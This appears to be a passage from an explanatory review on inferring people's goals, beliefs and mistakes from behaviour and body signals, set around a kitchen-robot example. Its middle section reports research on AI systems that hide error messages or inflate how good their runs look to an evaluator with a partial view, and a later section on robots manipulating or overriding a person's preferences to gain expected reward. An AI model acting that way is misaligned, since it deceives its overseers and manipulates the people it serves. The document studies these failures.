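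Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, found similar correlations across 73 scenarios, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simple rule based on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, did about as well on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). An observer who knows what somebody wants can also use that person's path as evidence about what they have seen. In the second experiment, participants knew which food the student preferred but could not see where the carts were. They inferred the locations from his search, and the model correlated with their answers at 0.91.

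The 2011 paper suggests why beliefs are harder to infer. A thirsty person's hand moves towards a glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. The students, like the dots, were fictional, so these correlations also measure only how closely a model agrees with human observers.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add temptation as a rival explanation. Their agents may hold false beliefs and may also discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. Such an agent can set out for one place and give in to a treat on the way. The observer has to infer its preferences together with its beliefs, its discount rate k, its noise level and whether it foresees its own lapses.

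In one example, a person reaches a vegetarian café by a long route past a closed noodle shop, although a shorter route leads past a doughnut shop. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Forty people who knew nothing about her tastes or knowledge wrote explanations of her route. Like the model, they favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. In another experiment, 120 people who knew that she was well informed and had seen her favour the café before judged explanations of either this route or one that ended at a doughnut shop. They rated temptation highest. The explanations people favoured depended heavily on what they already knew about her.

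In a third experiment, fifty people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54 per cent of them thought the person preferred the café. The model gave this a probability of 59 per cent. The margin of error was 7 points, so the human result is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it shows that people do more than count choices.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends inverse planning to more mental states, using a single model structure to infer desires, beliefs about the physical surroundings and beliefs about relationships. This could matter in the kitchen, where the woman may be fetching the bottle because she thinks her husband wants it.

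Other work tries to make the calculation feasible. An exact method has to plan ahead for every combination of goal and belief, and there may be infinitely many. *MindZero* (2026) instead trains a multimodal language model to output likely hypotheses and their probabilities directly. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), a 2025 method called LIMP uses language-based inverse planning to reason about beliefs, goals and social interactions. Training data often don't record what a person believed at each moment, so *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) treats beliefs as hidden variables and looks for the ones that best explain the actions.

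None of these methods can extract more information from the woman's first move than it contains. A language model might well choose between the two explanations using what it has learned about people in general, but that knowledge is part of the prior and may be wrong about her.

### Looking for inferred beliefs in the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem with animals, which cannot say what they believe. *Inverse rational control* starts from the idea that an animal may be rational but misinformed, so that it does what would be best if the world worked the way it thinks.

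Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, distinguish the true parameters of the task, which the experimenter knows, from the parameters θ of the animal's internal model. The latter cover how it thinks the world changes, how noisy its senses are and what it finds rewarding. The method first trains neural networks to act well under every θ in a chosen family. It then searches for the θ that maximises

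Σ [log O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)],

averaged over simulated sequences of observations, because the experimenter cannot see what the animal sensed. The first term measures how plausible an observation oₜ is in the true state sₜ, and the second how plausible the action is given the belief bₜ that the observations have produced.

They tested the method on a task called "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the agent must steer to where it was, judging its own movement only from the ground flowing past. From 500 pursuits of 5 to 15 time points each, the method recovered values close to the true θ. But the agents were simulated from the same family of models that the method searched, so its assumed choice model was guaranteed to be correct. A real animal may not fit any model in that family. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, told Cashin-Garbutt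 (2021), in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, that researchers may not have found the right reason for a behaviour.

Once the fit gives a belief for every moment, researchers can look for neural activity that varies with it. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu, Kwon and colleagues did this with an artificial neural network they had trained on a foraging task, as Pitkow explains in a summary of the work. They inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found the internal activity that carried them.

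Recordings from animals suggest that real brains also hold something of this kind. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports that a compressed form of prefrontal activity predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true state of the task did, as we would expect if the monkeys acted on their own estimates of that state. But desires also shape choices, so a signal that predicts choices may reflect beliefs, desires or both.

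*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* describes a signal of the mice's expectations at every level of processing, from sensory to motor regions. The researchers accept that in some of these regions the signal might be called motor preparation or attention, but argue that its properties matter more than its name. The difference is important for recovering goals, though, because a signal that only reflects the woman's preparation to move left will be the same whether she wants the cup and missed the swap or wants the bottle and knows about it. To tell these cases apart, a signal has to show where she thinks the cup is, whatever she is about to do. A prediction error has a similar weakness, since whether the bottle surprises her depends on what she expected to see.

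### Missing footage

Missing or faulty recordings can slow an inference or make it impossible. Suppose the woman knows where everything is. If the camera loses half its recordings at random, the observer needs about twice as many walks to learn the same amount. If the camera instead swaps left and right one time in five, a single recorded left turn raises the probability of the left-hand object from 50 to 73 per cent, rather than to 88. The observer can still settle the question with more recordings, provided they know the error rate. If the camera swaps left and right half the time, left and right turns produce the same recordings, and no amount of footage will help.

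A gap in the recording can even be informative. If the camera fails only when she turns right, and the observer knows this, a gap shows that she turned right.

Seeing only the start of a path usually delays identifying the person's goal but doesn't prevent it. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that infers which target a person is steering a cursor towards. On 194 test paths, it was right 74.6 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2 per cent after half and 98.7 per cent after three quarters. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers knew the possible targets and had calibrated the model on 1,968 paths with known goals.

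A short observation can reveal more about a person's goal than a long recording if it captures a state in which different goals call for different actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls these states "critical decision points" and describes a robot that steers people towards them. In the kitchen, the robot could block the shared stretch of counter so that the woman has to approach the cup and the bottle from different sides.

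Sometimes the observer misses the behaviour but sees its traces. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, point out that people infer a hurried departure from a door left open. The observer could use an open cupboard and a missing cup to infer much of what the camera missed.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did

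The roles reverse when the woman judges a robot's work. She is now the watcher, and the gap is in her own view. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback in this situation. An evaluator compares two runs of an AI system but sees only an observation of each, such as a log file. They assume that she prefers observation o to o′ with probability

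σ(β[(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

G lists the true return of every possible run, and B contains her beliefs about which run produced each observation. (BG)(o) is therefore the return she expects after seeing o.

If developers treat an evaluator's feedback as a judgement of the whole run when she saw only part of it, training rewards the AI for runs that look good to her. Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given run always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to her but is not truly optimal must differ from an optimal policy in at least one of two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI makes her overestimate its runs more than an optimal policy would, which raises its apparent score. In *overjustification*, it makes her underestimate its runs less, but actually performs worse. In their examples, an AI that installs software may hide error messages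 from an evaluator who is not suspicious enough. If she is too suspicious, it may produce long logs that she would rather not read.

Now suppose the developers know her beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all her feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here c is a constant. The set ker B contains the changes to the returns that average to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. The set im Γ contains the returns that some reward function on states could produce. Their overlap is the *ambiguity* that remains even with unlimited feedback.

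For example, the robot fetches the cup from a pantry that the woman cannot see into. When it comes back with the cup, she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it broke nothing, which is worth 10 to her, and a 25 per cent chance that it broke a glass, which is worth −4 overall. Her expected return is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 6.5. She would give the same feedback if a run with nothing broken were worth 5 to her and a run with a broken glass were worth 11, and a robot that learned those values would prefer to break glasses.

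Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best, and it remains even though the developers have made no mistake about her.

The ambiguity disappears if the structure of the reward rules out every hidden change. If the robot sometimes breaks a glass in front of her, and a run with a broken glass is worth the same to her wherever the glass breaks, her feedback on those runs reveals the −4. The value of 10 for a clean run then follows from the average. The ambiguity also disappears in the software example with the long logs, where Lang and colleagues find that no reward function on states could produce the one change her feedback would miss. It remains in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing error messages.

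If noise is the only problem with what the evaluator sees, her choices still determine the returns up to a constant, as long as the noise could in principle be undone and she updates by Bayes' rule without ruling out any run in advance.

Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents with a simulated evaluator in four toy cases. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three cases, while standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback still left some ambiguity. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Real evaluators are harder to model, since their beliefs differ and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies in which deceptive behaviour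 emerged when evaluators had a partial view or too little time.

One remedy they mention is to combine many easily collected judgements based on a partial view with a few harder-to-collect ones based on a full view. In the kitchen example, the woman would occasionally have to get up and look at the pantry floor.

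## Can a goal be recovered when the person's mistakes are unknown too?

So far the observer has known something about how the woman turns her wishes into actions. She was optimal, noisy in a known way, or sensible given her beliefs. A real observer has to work out both her wishes and her mistakes, usually from the same footage.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her skills, biases and mistakes. Mathematically, a planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so her behaviour is

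π = p(R).

The observer sees only the person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so observing more behaviour could not help. A planner p and a reward R are *compatible* with the person's behaviour if applying p to R gives π. The optimality, Boltzmann and MCE models are all planners that the observer chooses in advance.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

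For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p return π for every reward function. A woman who fetches the cup every morning may want the cup, the bottle or an empty kitchen, if she would fetch the cup whatever she wanted.

In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour under each reward function,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

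where the sum runs over all planners. Without a prior P(p), this probability is undefined. Watching her in a second kitchen, which helped with the ambiguities that Amin and Singh described, may not help here, because a planner that ignores her wishes in one kitchen can ignore them in the next.

These five pairs all fit a woman who always fetches the cup:

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot would do for her |
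|---|---|---|
| Competent: gets what she wants | Values having the cup | Bring the cup |
| Anti-competent: achieves the opposite of what she wants | Dislikes having the cup | Keep the cup away |
| Indifferent: fetches the cup whatever she wants | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she actually takes, 0 for all others | Copy her movements |
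| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she actually takes, 0 for all others | Anything except what she does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. All three only restate the behaviour, as a fixed routine, a liking for each movement or a dislike of each movement. The anti-competent pair follows from their definition of a planner's negative, −p(R) = p(−R), because applying −p to −R then gives p(R) again. Every explanation of her behaviour therefore has a counterpart in which she wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it.

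A robot that acts on the wrong pair can do a lot of damage. Its *regret* under a reward function is the best achievable return minus the return it gets. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that when a robot's reward signal is corrupt, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to a robot that knows nothing about the person's planner.

This follows from the mirror images. Let V(π) be the return of the robot's policy under R. Its regret under R is max V − V(π), and its regret under −R is V(π) − min V. These add up to max V − min V, the worst possible regret under R, so at least one is half of that or more. Suppose one of the two objects is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it always brings the cup, its regret could be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret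 is 1 either way, and no policy can guarantee less.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Few people would believe that the woman hates cups and is very bad at avoiding them. The obvious way to exclude such explanations is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

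The degenerate pairs are provably close to the simplest possible. Running p on R produces π for every compatible pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The greedy pair is not much more complex than the policy either, because it needs only the shortest program for π, a line that gives reward 1 when an action matches that program's output, and a short search for the highest-reward action. Suppose the shortest program for π has a million bits, and the code to run p on R and the code added for the greedy pair each take at most a hundred bits. Then no compatible pair is shorter than 999,900 bits, and the greedy pair is no longer than 1,000,100.

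They also prove that a pair (p, R) and its negative (−p, −R) are about equally simple, because a programmer can turn either one into the other by adding two minus signs.

Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which such additions are short. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character name 0 and every other pair has a very long name. Everyday programming languages make the additions short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

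Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still simple, and so are the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring both parts to be equally complex excludes all three, but it could still allow a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

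None of this shows that Occam's razor would reject the right answer. It would do so only if the "reasonable" pair, which fits human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but their arguments are mostly qualitative.

One argument is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that what counts as a mistake depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle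 about gambles. Some change their minds when they hear the other side. A description of the woman's mistakes would therefore include information about the judge, which her behaviour does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

### The comparison with physics

One objection is that the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, much as we explain behaviour by applying a planner to a reward function. Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as a universe that began as an empty void with a single law listing everything that will ever happen. That law would take little more code than the history itself, yet many people trust simplicity as a guide to the laws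 of nature.

Perhaps the woman's real wishes and mistakes are the shortest way to generate her behaviour. A degenerate pair would then have to contain them to reproduce it, which would make the pair slightly longer, and Occam's razor would reject it. The proofs are compatible with this. So are the arguments for the conjecture, because the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest. It could also contain more information than the behaviour without being longer. The law of gravity, for example, gives the paths of the planets and also the paths they would have taken around a heavier sun.

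The argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair has to generate both the woman's behaviour and a measure of how far she falls short of her wishes in each state. Under the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is the same in every state, so it takes almost no code to describe. A realistic pattern of shortfalls takes more code, unless some simple calculation can extract it from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a calculation or shown that none exists, so the conjecture is still open.

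The objection is weaker against the anti-competent pair because, even if the true pair is the simplest of all, its negative is almost as simple. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But there is no general reason why the true pair should be the shorter one. Searching for the highest value takes no more code than searching for the lowest, and whether a program stores her wishes as R or −R is a matter of convention.

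Occam's razor could also fail at a more basic level, because the simplest account of a human brain might have many components and no clear division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to decide which components a robot should respect as the person's wishes and which it should correct as mistakes.

### Preferences as a stance

One commenter suggested that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who incompetently pursues a bad one. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation people adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

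Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance works well for a program that plays Go. Armstrong's *preference stance* is for finding out what somebody wants in order to help them get it. An interpretation that predicts behaviour well can still be useless for helping. All five pairs in the table predict the woman's behaviour perfectly, but they imply different instructions for the robot.

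Armstrong argues that people feel confident about each other's wishes because they have evolved a similar capacity for empathy. They use it both to interpret others and to predict them, so successful predictions seem to confirm the interpretation. For a machine without this capacity, the same interpretation might be very complicated. "Thor is angry" is easy for people to understand, but as a theory it is much more complex than electromagnetism. In Armstrong's view, a superintelligent AI could predict humans perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

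One could object that a similar argument would prove that computers have no files. A complete simulation of a computer's circuits needn't mention files, yet people agree on what is stored on a disk. Preferences may likewise be an approximate but useful way of describing a person. This makes Armstrong's position less radical than it first appears, but somebody still has to specify what counts as a file or a preference before a machine can find one.

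### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about the planner or the reward function. These assumptions favour some planner-reward pairs over others, and observation alone cannot establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for them to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Boltzmann rationality includes a normative assumption that people more often choose what is better for them. This rules out the explanation that the woman hates cups but keeps fetching them. If the observer only needs to know whether she wants the cup or the bottle, this assumption may be enough.

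Recovering a whole reward function takes more assumptions. An observer could exclude the three degenerate pairs, but close variants would remain, such as one describing a woman who is competent on weekdays and indifferent at weekends. Excluding each variant takes another assumption, and the observer may end up specifying the reward function by hand.

Developers often make normative assumptions without noticing. Suppose they train a program to detect clickbait, using examples of headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. The developers observe the clicks and rely on their own judgement about what people really want. Many people would agree with that judgement, but it may not hold in another culture or for new kinds of content.

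Other possible normative assumptions are that regret reveals a mistake or that an emotional reaction reveals what a person values. Even a perfect model of the brain might not remove the need for such an assumption, because we would also need a rule for translating brain states into preferences, as Steven Byrnes suggested in an exchange with Armstrong.

The choice of assumption matters especially when an AI system can influence the person it learns from. A system might show someone manipulative advertisements, observe that they buy the product and infer that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. We can't tell whether the advertisements did this without already knowing what the person wanted.

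A robot that maximises expected reward may have an incentive to override people. Suppose an ordinary morning is worth 0.5 to the woman, which is the best she can get. The robot could also manipulate her into humming all day, which would make the morning worth 1 if she now wants to hum, but 0.499 if her wishes stay the same and the humming is a slight nuisance. If the robot assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to her now wanting to hum, it expects 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, from manipulating her, which is more than the 0.5 it expects from leaving her alone. If she is not fully rational to begin with, the robot could gain more by taking over her decisions.

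### When the choice model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers usually choose a planner, such as the Boltzmann model, and hope that it is close enough to how the person actually behaves. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the person's behaviour can differ from the standard models while the reward function inferred from unlimited data remains accurate enough. To meet their weaker standard, the inferred reward function must have the same optimal policies as the true one. To meet the stronger standard, it must rank all policies in the same order.

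The optimality model tolerates no mismatch under either standard. The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard whenever the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann and MCE models tolerate only a wrong β or a wrong α, the harmless mistakes already described.

For example, suppose the cup is worth 3 to the woman, the bottle 2 and the jug 0, but the jug is closest to her hand. She takes the cup 50 per cent of the time, the jug 40 per cent and the bottle 10 per cent. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 correctly infers that she likes the cup best, but also infers that the jug is worth 1.4 more to her than the bottle. The robot will therefore bring her the jug instead of the bottle when the cups run out.

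A wrong discount factor or transition rule can make the model fail even the weaker standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would lead to similar optimal policies, but left the question for later. They returned to the effect of small errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In a longer paper that year, they explain that however small the mistake in the discount factor or transition rule, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the opposite ranking. At 0.5, the inferred and true reward functions are almost unrelated.

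An observer can easily get the discount factor wrong because impatience can look like a difference in taste. Suppose the woman can have the bottle now or the cup two steps later. The bottle is worth 8 to her and the cup 10, but her discount factor is 0.8, so the delayed cup is worth only 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, and she usually takes the bottle. An observer who knows that β = 1 and that the bottle is worth 8, but who assumes a discount factor of 0.95, infers that the cup is worth 6.4 / 0.95², or about 7.1. A robot that uses this estimate and can deliver either one immediately will bring the bottle, although she would rather have the cup.

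In this example, a smaller mistake does less harm. If the observer assumes 0.81, the inferred value of the cup is about 9.8, and the robot brings the right object. Like the earlier result on discount factors, the theorem describes the worst case over all reward functions.

Small errors in the observed choice probabilities cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate prove that a choice model can withstand such errors only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different behaviour, and that no continuous choice model meets this condition. If two women have β = 1, and one values the cup 0.001 more than the bottle while the other values it 0.001 less, the first takes the cup 50.025 per cent of the time and the second 49.975 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, but an error of a twentieth of a percentage point could make one look like the other.

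Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, and suggest that researchers could exclude the reward functions of such people. Their measure of distance also ignores scale, so reversing a tiny preference counts as a total failure. If a robot in the kitchen confused these two women, it would matter very little.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for a narrower problem. They assume that the reward function has a known form with unknown parameters θ, and that the data would identify θ if the choice model were correct. They measure the mismatch between the assumed model and the person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model matches how the person chooses and grows as the two differ.

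Hong and colleagues also found a worst case for continuous actions, such as the distance someone moves a hand. For any recording and any assumed model, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the probabilities only at the exact movements in the recording. An example would be a woman who has a special tendency to reach exactly 31.4 centimetres, but not 31.3 or 31.5. They consider such cases unlikely in practice.

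Their positive result assumes that both policies are *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for the cup makes an action less likely, raising it further will not make that action more likely again. This seems natural, although Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where it fails. When it holds,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

Here θ̃ is the inferred value, θ* is the true value, π̃ is the assumed policy, π* is the person's actual policy, and c measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. The left side averages over possible recordings, and the right side averages over the states the person visits. Halving the KL divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error.

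For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. In a kitchen with five actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to about 91. By comparison, the divergence between a woman who takes the cup 88 per cent of the time and an observer's model in which she tosses a coin is only 0.33. The limit is therefore far too loose to be much use in a particular kitchen, but it does fall to zero as the mistake disappears.

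The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that θ is identifiable, which rules out the potential shaping and S′-redistribution behind Skalse and Abate's results on wrong discount factors and transition rules. They also measure the error in θ rather than the harm a robot would do by acting on the inferred θ, and they acknowledge that a small error could cause a large loss in some new environments.

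Hong and colleagues tested their prediction with simulated people in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Some of these people underestimated how often they would slip, some were short-sighted, and some were still learning the game. In each case, small mismatches led to small errors in the inferred goal.

They also collected games from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gradually changed the assumed model of the player from near-optimal play to the imitation. The estimate of the players' goal improved as the model became more realistic, which is encouraging evidence that better models of people help. But the goal was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and a policy trained on the ten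 players' pooled games stood in for a person.

### Learning from mistakes

If better models of human mistakes help so much, a robot could try to learn them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge, and that learning them had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality. They attributed the limited benefit to their neural network, which was less reliable than an exact planning method.

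Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot needs some prior knowledge, because if it learns the planner and the reward function together from the same behaviour, it can explain any action as either something the person wanted or a mistake. They see promise in starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit the behaviour. This starting point acts as a normative assumption, because it makes the robot look first for explanations in which people mostly do what is good for them.

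Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked in *Human irrationality* how much an observer who already knew a person's biases could learn about their goals. They simulated people by changing one part of a perfectly rational planner's calculation at a time. Some simulated people were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance, and some looked only a few steps ahead. In 20 small random environments, an exact Bayesian observer tried to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates from their behaviour.

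For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at least one setting made the simulated people's goals easier to infer from 30 steps of behaviour than those of perfectly rational people. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Systematic mistakes can therefore reveal more than perfect choices, as Boltzmann noise can, if they vary with what the person wants.

In a driving simulation, drivers who planned less far ahead revealed more about their preferences. Each driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed partly in how much they rewarded speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, so the observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. Among those who planned only three steps ahead, the ones who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. On average, drivers who planned three steps ahead gave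 the observer about as much information as narrowing four equally likely reward functions down to two.

This advantage depends on modelling the mistake correctly. An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than by ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Suppose the cup is two steps away, the bottle is six steps away, and the woman looks only three steps ahead. She takes the cup without considering the bottle. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will treat this as evidence that she doesn't value the bottle much more than the cup, but an observer who knows how far ahead she looks will draw no conclusion about the bottle.

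An imperfect model of a person's mistakes can still help. In many of the simulations, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did using a model that confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that a robot can learn more from them.

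The experiments used simulated people because real people's reward functions are unknown. Researchers could ask people what they want, but would then have to assume how biases affect the answers. If those assumptions were wrong, the researchers could match people's behaviour to the wrong wishes and learn the wrong planner, and the data might not reveal the mistake.

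## What do EEG and other body sensors measure, and how noisy is the reading?

The woman now sits at the table in an EEG cap and watches the robot arm start towards the bottle. The robot has to infer from her brain activity whether it is making a mistake, but the voltages it receives also reflect her blinks, her muscle tension and whatever else her brain is doing.

### From scalp voltages to a label

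When one nerve cell signals to another, it briefly changes the flow of ions across the receiving cell's membrane. EEG electrodes measure the sum of many such changes happening at once (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*). EEG can follow changes from one millisecond to the next, but shows only roughly where in the brain they occur.

The response to a single event is usually too small to see in the raw recording, so researchers repeat the event and average the results. Stewardson and Sambrook's *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials* describes a typical procedure. They recorded from 61 electrodes a thousand times a second and filtered out slow drifts and fast interference. They then kept the segment from 300 milliseconds before each feedback symbol to 700 milliseconds after it, and measured every voltage relative to the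 average just before the symbol appeared. They discarded segments with eye movements or sudden jumps in voltage, which left 73 per cent of the trials, or about 95 for each of four conditions. A robot that discarded readings at that rate would have no feedback on about a quarter of its steps. They also excluded eight of their 64 volunteers because of such disturbances.

Averaging n trials divides random noise by √n. Suppose a bad outcome changes the voltage at one electrode by 2.3 microvolts (millionths of a volt) compared with a good one, and the background activity has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. In an average of 96 trials, the noise falls to about 1 microvolt, and the difference is visible. On a single trial, a robot using the best cut-off for that electrode and moment would be right only about 55 per cent of the time. To reach 75 per cent, it would need to combine about 35 independent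 measurements of this quality. Neighbouring electrodes and moments share much of their noise, so hundreds of voltages may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent measurements.

In an averaged recording, an ErrP has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Researchers use several names for its parts and for related signals. The *error-related negativity* (ERN) follows a person's own wrong response. The *feedback-related negativity* (FRN) appears about 250 milliseconds after feedback that is worse than expected, according to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review of what these signals could reveal about people who supervise machines. Researchers usually measure the FRN as the difference between responses to bad and good outcomes. Many researchers now think good outcomes produce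 most of this difference, and call it the *reward positivity*. The *P300* is a large positive wave that begins around 300 milliseconds after a rare or important event and overlaps with the other signals.

The EEG response to one's own mistakes, called the error-related negativity (ERN), is more consistent across people than the response to feedback, called the reward positivity. *Differentiating electrophysiological indices of internal and external performance monitoring* reports that, across 128 people, the average ERN effect was 1.28 times its standard deviation, compared with 0.97 for the reward positivity. If individual effects follow a bell curve, about 90 per cent of people show the ERN effect in the expected direction and 83 per cent show the reward positivity effect, even after each person's trials are averaged.

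To train a decoder, researchers need a calibration session in which they already know the right answer. They might tell the woman that the cup is the target and have the robot make 100 moves towards it and 100 towards the bottle. For each move, they collect the voltages at chosen electrodes and times in a list x and attach the label "correct" or "error". A simple decoder then computes

P(error | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c))),

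where the training procedure chooses the weights w and the constant c to make the known labels as probable as possible. The researchers test the decoder on moves that they left out of the training.

The resulting probability assumes that errors are as common as they were during calibration. If half of the calibration moves were errors and the decoder outputs 75 per cent, the odds of an error are 3 to 1. If only 5 per cent of the robot's moves at home are errors, the robot has to multiply these odds by 5/95, which reduces the probability of an error to 14 per cent.

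### Other sensors

Most alternatives to EEG are slower, and the delays below are approximate.

| Signal | Typical delay | What drives it | What it is most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| fNIRS (infrared light that tracks blood oxygen in the brain) | Peaks about 5 seconds after the event | Local brain activity, but also blood flow in the scalp | Judging a stretch of behaviour |
| Pupil size | Half a second to 2 seconds | Light, arousal, mental effort | Detecting a reaction |
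| Skin conductance | 1 to 5 seconds | Sweating from any kind of arousal, and heat | Detecting a reaction |
| Heart rate | One to several seconds | Breathing, posture, exertion, arousal | Detecting a reaction |
| Muscle activity | Begins just before the movement | The person's own movements and muscle tension | Anticipating an action |
| Gaze | Often reaches an object before the hand does | Current interest, and anything that catches the eye | Anticipating an action |

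Gaze and arm muscles mainly show what the woman is about to do, so they are most useful when she is the one acting. Pupils, sweat and heart rate can show that something affected her, but delight and annoyance may look much the same in these signals. Facial muscles are an exception, since frowning and smiling use different muscles.

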